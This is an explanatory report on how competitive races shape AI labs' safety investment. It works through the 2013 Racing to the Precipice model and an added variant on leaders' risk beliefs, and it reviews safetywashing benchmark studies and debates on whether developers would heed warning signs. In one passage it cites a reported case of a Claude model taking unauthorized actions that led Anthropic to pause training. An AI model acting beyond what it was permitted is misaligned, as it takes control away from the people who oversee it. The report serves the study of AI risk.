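# How AI labs' safety investment changes during a race, and what leaders' beliefs about existential risk do to it

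## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and leaders of several of them have warned publicly that such systems could cause human extinction. Each company also decides how much effort to put into making its systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that decision, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each chooses its level of precaution once. Real companies make this choice repeatedly and can change it. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and assigned more than a hundred additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had chosen differently earlier that year.

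The question is whether an AI lab invests more in safety when its leaders come to believe that their work could end humanity, and what else affects that investment. It has three parts. Does safety investment change from one period to the next? If so, is a change in the leaders' belief the cause? And does the change last under competition, or does the lab reverse it once a rival has gained on it? The parts need different evidence. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff in the same month as a security breach, a new law and a leader's change of mind. Its safety investment has changed, but nobody can yet say why, and it will take another year to see whether the new staff stay in safety work.

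### Terms

In this report, a *lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The thousands of firms that only sell products running on these models are not labs. Labs are in a *race* when the first to finish gains far more than the rest and working carefully takes more time. Two restaurants hurrying to open before the holidays are in a similar race, and each has some reason to put off its fire inspection. *Capability research* is work meant to make AI systems more powerful.

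An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" more loosely, for disasters that humanity would survive.

In a *static model*, every player decides once and cannot revise, like buyers who submit sealed offers for a house. In a *dynamic model*, players decide repeatedly and can react to events and each other, like bidders at an open auction. Both kinds of model rely on the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Such a set is stable, but it can leave every player worse off than another would. For example, when everyone at a stadium stands up to see the pitch, nobody gains by sitting down alone, although they would all be more comfortable if everyone sat.

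Modellers usually represent a developer's precautions as one number, the *safety level*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Armstrong and colleagues also use this number as the probability that the winner's AI turns out well, so in their model more precaution always makes the AI safer. Real labs can't set safety directly, because they can spend heavily on precautions that fail. Outsiders mostly see the spending.

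### Four forms of safety investment

*Safety investment* means the staff, computing power and money that a lab devotes to making its systems safe, and the delay it accepts for that purpose. A lab can change one of these without changing the others. It can hire fifty safety researchers but give them too few of the specialised chips they need to test a large model. It can pay outside auditors without moving any of its own employees to safety work. It can also postpone a model for a month, which may not appear in any safety budget, and then fail to use the time for safety work.

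Staff numbers are the easiest measure of safety investment to announce and perhaps the easiest to misread. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. A transfer like this immediately raises the headcount of the teams that receive the engineers. It need not raise the wage bill, because what the company mainly gives up is the features those engineers would otherwise have built. Nor does the transfer itself make a product engineer a specialist in AI safety.

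Delay is harder still to measure, because a lab can delay different things. *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, from the newsletter mtslive, distinguishes OpenAI's earlier decisions to hold back a release (the full GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-4 for seven months) from its August 2026 decision to pause some training. Holding back a finished model protects the public from it, but the lab's own researchers can still use it. Pausing training slows the model's development, though often only part of it. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

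Postponing training can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the postponement lasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Under the group's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspected that the model somewhat understates the effect. A shorter delay, repeated for each new model, did better in the same exercise. If a lab waited 14 days before letting each new model help with capability research, throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These forecasts come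 from a model with wide uncertainty, but they are enough to show that the length of a delay is a poor measure of its effect.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that a delay took place. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for the training run or would see the day it began. The blogger still believed the company had moved something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

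Investment of money or computing power can also be measured as a share of the lab's resources or as an amount. One can rise while the other falls, so a spokesperson and a critic can truthfully report opposite changes at the same lab. In an invented example, a lab has 100 units of resources and gives 10 percent of them, or 10 units, to safety. Some years later it has 1,000 units and gives 6 percent, or 60 units. The amount has grown sixfold while the share has fallen by two fifths, and the resources for everything else the lab does have grown from 90 units to 940.

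Whether the amount or the share of safety investment matters more depends on the problem that safety work has to solve. If researchers could find one reliable method for detecting deception in any model, large or small, the amount would matter more. If every new capability brings its own hazards to find and repair, safety work has to keep up with capability research, and the share is the better guide. This second view is the reason for *pacing*, which means slowing capability research so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough by itself. A lab that follows his argument could improve the balance between safety and capability research without adding anyone to its safety teams.

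### What counts as safety work

Such counting requires separating safety work from other work, which is often impossible. For example, training a model to follow instructions may prevent harm that its user never wanted, but it also makes the model a better product.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models) overlap with capability benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and reduced them to one number per model. That number captured about 71 percent of the variation between models, the most a single number could. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the same order, zero no relation, and minus 100 percent the reverse order.

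The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average, so by this measure the two safety tests looked much like further tests of capability. MT-Bench correlates with capability because people prefer answers from cleverer models, so a lab that trains a model towards what people prefer is partly training it to be clever.

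On other tests, more capable models did worse on safety. They were more sycophantic, meaning readier to repeat the user's own opinion, and the correlation between capability and safety there was minus 66.8 percent. They also knew more that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and they called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Work on truthfulness may still be useful, but the scores would probably have risen anyway as models grew, so a lab that reports higher scores has not yet shown that it invested in safety.

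*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), complicates this picture more than it overturns it. The audit found that how closely safety scores track capability can depend on the scoring rule. One common summary score, F1, correlated with a well-known knowledge test at 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that a model correctly leaves alone, correlated with the same test at only 0.04 to 0.32. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. One in the audit fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among twenty. That is some reason for caution about the 2024 figures too, although they rest on more than nine models.

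Safety tests also do not agree well with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks did not. The paper does not attribute this to bad test design, because a single safety concept may cover several separate properties. The meaning of "safer" is also unclear. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one may judge less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot.

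Test scores therefore can't settle how much of a lab's work was safety work, and anyone who studies the record has to start from the labs' own labels. Labs sometimes apply those labels generously. Of the three teams that received Anthropic's 150 engineers, the reliability and privacy teams do work that paying customers want anyway. Because some safety work improves the product, a lab would fund some of it even if its leaders thought talk of extinction absurd. Investment that reduces a lab's revenue or lead is better evidence that its leaders are worried, though they may be worried about lawsuits or thieves.

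### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

"Leaders believe that AI is dangerous" can mean at least three things. A leader may believe that AI could one day be catastrophic, that the next model could be, or that the lab's own restraint would reduce the danger. A leader can hold the first belief without the second or the third. On the third, a leader may be like a fisherman who is certain that the cod are disappearing and that keeping his one boat in port would save hardly any.

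The belief about the distant future may be the weakest guide to what a lab does from month to month, because a leader can hold it for years while spending rises and falls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dated his involvement in work on AI's risks to 2016, long before he called for a slowdown. Belief about the next model bears more directly on what a lab does this month. When OpenAI explained its pause, it pointed to the growing risks of developing and testing its models internally, before any release. Such a belief need not concern extinction, since a leader who fears only that the next model will break into other companies' computers has reason enough to hold it back.

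Whether a lab's own restraint would reduce the risk of catastrophe is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how much slowing down lowers the lab's chance of winning. In an invented example, a leader believes that the first lab to finish will decide the outcome. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her lab wins and 20 percent if a less careful rival does, and she gives her lab a 60 percent chance of winning. The total risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 percent. Slowing down would halve the risk from her own system to 5 percent. If it also cut her chance of winning to 20 percent, the total risk would rise to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20, or 17 percent. If it cut her chance only to 50 percent, the total would fall to 12.5 percent.

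If she comes to believe that AI is twice as dangerous as she had thought, whoever builds it, her estimate of the total risk rises from 14 to 28 percent if she keeps her pace and from 17 to 34 percent if she slows down. She still has no reason to slow down alone, because she thinks the rival is more dangerous. If she had put the risk from each lab at 10 percent, slowing down could never have raised the total, however far behind it left her. If both labs halved their risks without changing the odds of winning, the original 14 percent would fall to 7, so a leader can consistently refuse to slow down alone and ask for a rule that binds everyone.

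In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He also signed an open letter in which, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believes safe AI is possible, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

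These are *stated beliefs*, meaning what a leader says about risk, which may differ from what he thinks. A chief executive speaks to employees, regulators and investors at once, and Anthropic had made its stock market debut eleven days before the November essay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Critics who take Amodei at his word still find a gap in his argument. Lifland doubts that any country can make the risk very small by slowing down unilaterally, since he thinks this would take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show whether he keeps building only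 because of his rivals.

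## 2013: a race model in which safety is chosen once

A developer may take few precautions because it doubts the danger, or because it fears that a rival will finish first. Armstrong and colleagues modelled only the fear of rivals. Every team in their model knows exactly how dangerous its work is and would take complete precautions if it had no competitors, but often takes far fewer when it has them. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the model as a report in October 2013.

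### The rules of the race

Each of the n teams in the race has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random, independent of the others', and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Every team then chooses its safety level, s. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

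The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.4 and 0.5, so the less capable team wins. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent, compared with 50 percent if the more capable team had won.

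A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds the rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, at which a firm considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. They also note that any event that destroys the technology's value for every team equally counts as a disaster, so a complete ban after an accident might count as well as extinction.

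Because safety always runs from 0 to 1, the maximum capability µ measures how far apart the teams' abilities can be, relative to the advantage a team gives up by taking full precautions. With µ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. With µ = 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap, and skipping precautions rarely decides the race. As µ approaches 0, ability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

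### How much safety the teams choose

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew what money and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

Since every team is in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which all choose the same safety level, s. To find it, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay at s.

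The cut raises the team's score by ε, so it now beats a rival that would have finished ahead by less than ε. With two teams, the chance that the rival's lead was that small is about ε/µ. With more teams there are more rivals to overtake, but overtaking any one of them is less likely to win the race. These two effects cancel, so the chance of winning still rises by ε/µ. Winning gives the team s, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so a win is worth es more than a loss. The expected gain from the cut is therefore es × ε/µ.

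The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, because otherwise the team would want to change its choice:

es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

When the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

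With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The gain from reducing safety is the same, but a team that expects only a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to make its AI safe. Halving the enmity between two teams to e = 0.5 has a larger effect, because they then choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

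These differences come from the number of competitors and what each stands to lose if another wins, not from a change of mind about the danger. That is why Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers, shared technology and trust between teams. Bova and colleagues examined a more specific remedy, a "windfall clause", under which developers pledge to give away part of any extreme profits. The pledge makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so it works like a cut in enmity. If firms pledge half of the windfall and consider a donation half as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by a third under their formula. In the example with two teams, that would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 to 25 percent.

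### Why information raises the risk

Next, let each team know its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. This is the case of private information. A strong team now expects to win and has a success to protect, while a weak team can hope to win only by taking risks. In equilibrium a team chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is half the team's capability, so a team at 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and a team at 0.2 chooses 0.1. The most capable team always wins. Averaging over the capabilities that the winner might have gives a chance of disaster of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is below en − e + 1. With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, that is two thirds.

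With public information, every team knows every capability, and the leader's choice depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team has to choose s − Δ to draw level. Winning would then give the second team an expected payoff of s − Δ, the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to challenge when s − Δ exceeds (1 − e)s, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that avoids a challenge. This is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

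With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader runs an 80 percent chance of disaster in a race that it is going to win. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no larger than e. With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, this too comes to two thirds. For larger µ, Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas for private and public information. Those formulas produce the last two rows for public information and the last row for private information in this table of the chance of disaster, in percent:

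| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 23 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. Each team then has an even chance against each rival, so it always has a possible success to protect. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones know they have little to lose by cutting safety.

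Teams may know only their own capability (private information) or everyone's (public information), and either can be worse depending on the circumstances. With private information, a winner that takes risks must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. In the last row, this requires both teams to have a capability below 2, which happens one time in four. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. In the last row, that means a lead of less than 1, which happens seven times in sixteen. The order can reverse at lower enmity, as in the third row. There, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 or more chooses complete safety, while with private information even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only two thirds.

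More competitors usually make disaster more likely, but private information also produces an exception. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent for two teams and half a percent for five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### Winning by a hair

In the 2013 model the higher score wins for certain, however small the difference. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, traces the race to the bottom to this rule. A team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a sliver of safety, and almost no added danger could outweigh that. The post replaces the certain win with a chance of winning, and the choice becomes less lopsided. A developer should then move resources from safety to capability only if

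(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

In a hypothetical example, moving a group of researchers to capability work makes a lab's AI 10 percent less likely to be safe and the lab 20 percent more likely to win. Because the percentage drop in safety is half the percentage gain in the chance of winning, the move helps the lab only if a rival's victory would be worth less than half as much to it as its own. If the rival is careful enough, its victory may be worth more to the lab than the lab's own, and then the lab should move researchers to safety work instead.

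One reader, who had summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, drew from it a better explanation of the information result. Without information, a team can't be sure how much safety it must give up to win, and any source of that uncertainty removes the reward for taking a tiny extra risk. The reader added that real developers are unsure who will win anyway and can still earn a great deal by coming second, so more information about one another would probably do little harm.

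*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that this conclusion is partly right. It adds luck to the model for two competing states, using a quantity called decisiveness. At zero decisiveness the race is a coin toss, and as decisiveness rises the outcome approaches the 2013 rule that the higher score always wins. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness was high. In one plotted example, it became riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a state with a score 0.2 above its rival's wins about 77 percent of the time. So in a race with plenty of luck, it may be harmless, or even helpful, for rivals to learn about each other. But at every level of decisiveness, states that knew only their own capability were no safer than states that knew nothing.

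Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Developers test dangerous systems during the race, and the eventual loser's tests can go wrong too. If both teams' precautions count equally, safety in the basic example (no information, no luck, µ = 1, e = 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because a team's own precautions are now only half as effective at protecting the AI it hopes to win with, while cutting them still raises its score as much as before.

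### What the model does and does not hold fixed

In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety levels only once. This assumption is open to a sound objection, because a real lab's safety investment may change radically before anyone builds the AI, above all if its leaders come to believe that their current work poses an existential risk. The safety level itself is a result of the model, not an assumption, and it depends on the number of teams, their enmity, the range of their capabilities and what they know.

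The model fixes three other things. Each team chooses its safety level once, which is why Bova and colleagues call it a "static n-player game". The link between precautions and disaster is known, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster, and no team can discover otherwise. All teams share that belief, so none is more worried than another or becomes more worried during the race.

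Armstrong and colleagues knew that the single decision was a simplification. In a footnote they list possible refinements, including "a dynamic process to determine the outcome", but say that the simple model is enough for useful insights. They are more guarded in the abstract of the journal version, published in *AI and Society* in 2016, where they make their practical advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

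"Racing to the Precipice" also describes how teams might reach the equilibrium in practice. If the race takes some time, there is a "persistent ratchet effect" in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. The paper does not model this process, but one can work through a simple version. Suppose two teams, with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, both start with complete precautions and take turns making the best reply to the other's latest choice. The first team lowers its safety to 0.82, the second replies with 0.70, and the next choices are 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, approaching 0.5.

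Safety can also rise, however, so this process is not a ratchet. If the same two teams begin with no precautions, the successive replies are 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48, and safety rises towards 0.5. When neither team takes precautions, winning is worthless, so the first team to move is willing to give up some of its chance of winning in exchange for an AI that might work. A rise in a real lab's safety investment therefore does not prove that its leaders have changed their minds, since the lab may have been less careful than its own interest required.

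Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that a race may lead to minimal precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, notes from March 2015 by the organiser of a LessWrong reading group on the book, points out that in many race models safety falls below what one would want but not to the minimum, because a team that spent nothing on safety would gain nothing of value by winning.

Taking turns still approximates a dynamic model poorly, because the two teams never look ahead or learn about the danger, and nothing happens to them between choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to describing change over time when they apply their model to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending then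 grew enormously, and the project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the change as a rise in decisiveness, since officials had become surer that effort would bring success.

The method is to compare two static races, one with low decisiveness and one with high, and to treat the difference as a change over time. This is reasonable, but several quantities may have changed at once. The United States entered the war in December 1941, and its enmity towards Germany presumably rose along with its physicists' confidence, so the example cannot separate their effects.

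Timing also matters if some safety work can be done only when the rest of the system is nearly finished. Bostrom, one of the model's creators, considered this case in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. His example is a control method that takes six more months to design, install and test. A developer with a lead of less than six months cannot do this work without letting a rival pass. In the 2013 model, a lead of a given size allows a given amount of safety, whenever the team uses it. In Bostrom's account, the developer must still have its lead near the end. A lab might therefore harm safety by using up its lead on early precautions, if it then had no time for the work that mattered most.

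A comment on the 2018 post describes a problem that would appear much sooner. The commenter proposed modeling AI development as a repeated game with hundreds of rounds, in which each developer receives resources and power every round in proportion to its investment in capability. A company that has nothing profitable to show can't build a research team of a hundred people. Caution sets a lab back more in this game than in the 2013 model, because a lab that slows down this year has less to spend next year on everything, including safety. Its leaders might become convinced of the danger only after they have lost the resources to act on it.

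The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and questioned whether safety and capability trade off against each other. He suggested that customers may prefer ethical companies, and that an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. In the model's terms, such precautions would not lower a team's score, so a lab would take them whatever its leaders believed about the risk. A reader replied that nobody needs to intervene where incentives already favour safety, so attention should go to the cases where they don't. That is a fair point about where to direct effort, but if Brundage is right, labs in a race will still invest more in safety than the formula implies.

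Theorists have since built models in which developers choose repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several and credits the 2013 model with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### Adding belief to the model

The 2013 model can include teams' beliefs about risk and still have them choose safety only once. The following extension is an illustration added here, not part of Armstrong and colleagues' work. It keeps their rules and uses their no-information case. The true chance of disaster is still 1 − s, but a team thinks it is ρ(1 − s), where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. A team with ρ = 1 estimates the risk correctly, while a team with ρ = 0.4 thinks it is two fifths of its real size.

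The derivation runs as before. The team now believes that an AI built at safety level s works with probability 1 − ρ(1 − s), so it values a win over a loss at e times that amount. If it cuts its safety by ε, it thinks the danger grows by only ρε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

e(1 − ρ(1 − s))/µ = ρ/n, and therefore s = 1 − 1/ρ + µ/(en).

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the team chooses 0 or 1, respectively. When ρ = 1, the formula is the same as the original.

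When two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 share the same belief ρ, they choose a safety level of 0.5 at ρ = 1, 0.39 at 0.9, and only 0.25 at 0.8. At two thirds or less they take no precautions, and disaster is certain. If both teams' ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.6, they would think the danger three times as large and still take no precautions. A further rise from 0.6 to 1 would halve the real chance of disaster. An observer who followed real leaders' statements during the first rise might well conclude, too early, that their beliefs had no effect on their conduct.

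Even at ρ = 1, when both teams understand the danger perfectly, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The remaining risk comes from racing, so lower enmity or an agreement that binds both teams could remove it, but more conviction about the odds can't.

When only one team is convinced (ρ = 1), the other is sceptical (ρ = 0.4), and each knows what the other believes, the sceptical team takes no precautions. If the convinced team chooses safety level s, it wins only when its capability exceeds the sceptical team's by more than s, which happens with probability (1 − s)²/2. At e = 1 the convinced team places no value on a rival's success, so it maximises s(1 − s)²/2 by choosing s = 1/3, and it wins with probability 2/9. Taking no precautions is still the sceptical team's best response to that choice.

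The race ends well only if the convinced team wins and its AI works, which has a probability of 2/9 × 1/3, or about 7 percent. Convincing one team therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 100 to about 93 percent. The convinced team is also less careful than it would be against an equally convinced rival (one third instead of one half), because it has to offset some of the advantage the sceptic gains by taking no precautions.

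This result depends on high enmity, where each team considers the other's victory a calamity. When enmity is lower, one team's belief in the risk can help a good deal. If both teams' enmity is e = 0.5 and nothing else changes, the convinced team chooses a safety level of 0.6, the sceptic raises its own from 0 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 100 to about 54 percent. Although the sceptic does not share the other team's fear, it takes some care because it minds losing less, especially to a careful rival.

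Leaders may change their minds about how bad a disaster would be, as well as how likely it is. In this model, that changes their enmity, because e compares a rival's success with a disaster. In a hypothetical example, a leader values her own lab's success at 100 and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0, since her company fails either way. Her enmity is 1. She then comes to see the disaster as human extinction and values it at minus 900. Her own success is now 1,000 points better than a disaster and a rival's success is 900 points better, so her enmity drops to 0.1. If the leaders of both teams think this way, the formula gives complete safety, even at ρ = 0.4.

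The 2018 post reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an unsafe AI would be far worse than a rival's victory, it hardly matters who wins, and a developer has little reason to trade safety for speed. An enmity of 1 is easier to imagine in a leader who fears a ruined company than in one who fears extinction. A leader who fears extinction can still have high enmity, though, if he thinks a particular rival's success would be almost as bad. Amodei's worry about leaving AI to authoritarian powers could have this effect. Whether a belief in existential risk slows a lab down may therefore depend as much on its leaders' views of their competitors as on their views of AI.

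The extension also changes the meaning of the information result. In the 2013 model, information concerns only capability. Teams already know the danger, so they learn nothing new about it when they learn how capable they are. Real research often reveals both, because an experiment that measures a lab's progress may also reveal what its system could do if misused or acting on its own.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know their capabilities and underestimate the danger equally. They then learn their capabilities and, at the same time, the true danger, so ρ rises to 1. The chance of disaster is now 67 percent, as in the first row of the table. Before they learned this, it was 100 percent if ρ was 0.4 and 61 percent if ρ was 0.9. Learning the truth makes the race safer if the teams had underestimated the danger enough that ρ was below 6/7, or about 0.86, and more dangerous if ρ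 was above that.

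## 2016 to 2023: would developers respond as the danger became visible?

In the 2013 model, teams know the danger from the start and choose their precautions once, so nobody becomes alarmed halfway through. Many informal forecasts of disaster also leave out growing alarm, with AI becoming more powerful each year while the people who build it carry on as before. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters often expect people to sleepwalk into disasters that those people would work hard to avoid. He called this error *sleepwalk bias*.

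Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that natural resources would run out, and the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. In most of these cases, he thought, a catastrophe could have happened if people had done nothing. He suggested that forecasters make such mistakes because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because they confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen unless somebody acts.

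A few examples can't establish how common the bias is. Readers responded with disasters that people could have prevented but didn't, such as the First World War, which followed more than a month of diplomatic crisis, and the sinking of the Titanic. One pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings. Schubert replied that he was claiming only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. He then listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the catastrophe arrives too fast, it is hard to observe, people are occupied with more immediate concerns, conflict or free-riding prevents action, or the problem is harder than people first thought. A race to build AI could meet all five, so even if the bias is real on average, it may be a poor guide to this case.

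Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a more specific argument about AI developers. In an August 2019 interview, published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without further help from the people then devoted to preventing it. He said the number felt far too confident, but he kept it. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Asya Bergal (2019) called the estimate unusually large, although a commenter on LessWrong questioned whether it was unusual among full-time safety researchers.

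Shah expected AI to improve gradually and to fail in smaller ways before it could fail fatally. He thought researchers would then fix the causes of these failures instead of patching the symptoms, and institutions would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His main evidence was the large body of research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept deploying those systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is evidence that researchers will work on a visible problem, but it is little evidence about whether a company would accept a costly delay.

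Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He quoted a story in which an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had objected that harm from a new, poorly understood and rapidly improving technology would frighten people much more. Barnett thought events by 2023 had strengthened that objection. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had organised a safety summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction, all while AI was still relatively harmless.

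This evidence concerns governments and public opinion, not how labs divide their budgets, and part of the government response was easily reversed when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In his most precise forecast, which is still unresolved, Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He also warned that governments might regulate hastily and badly. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most of his peers in effective altruism and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

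### Why there may be no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people would not agree it was time to act until it was too late. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of such systems.

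He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting alone responded 75 percent of the time, but one sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm people.

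In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that would work like a fire alarm, because people can explain away any single advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, observers learned partly that chess was easier than they had supposed. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told his brother that it was fifty years away.

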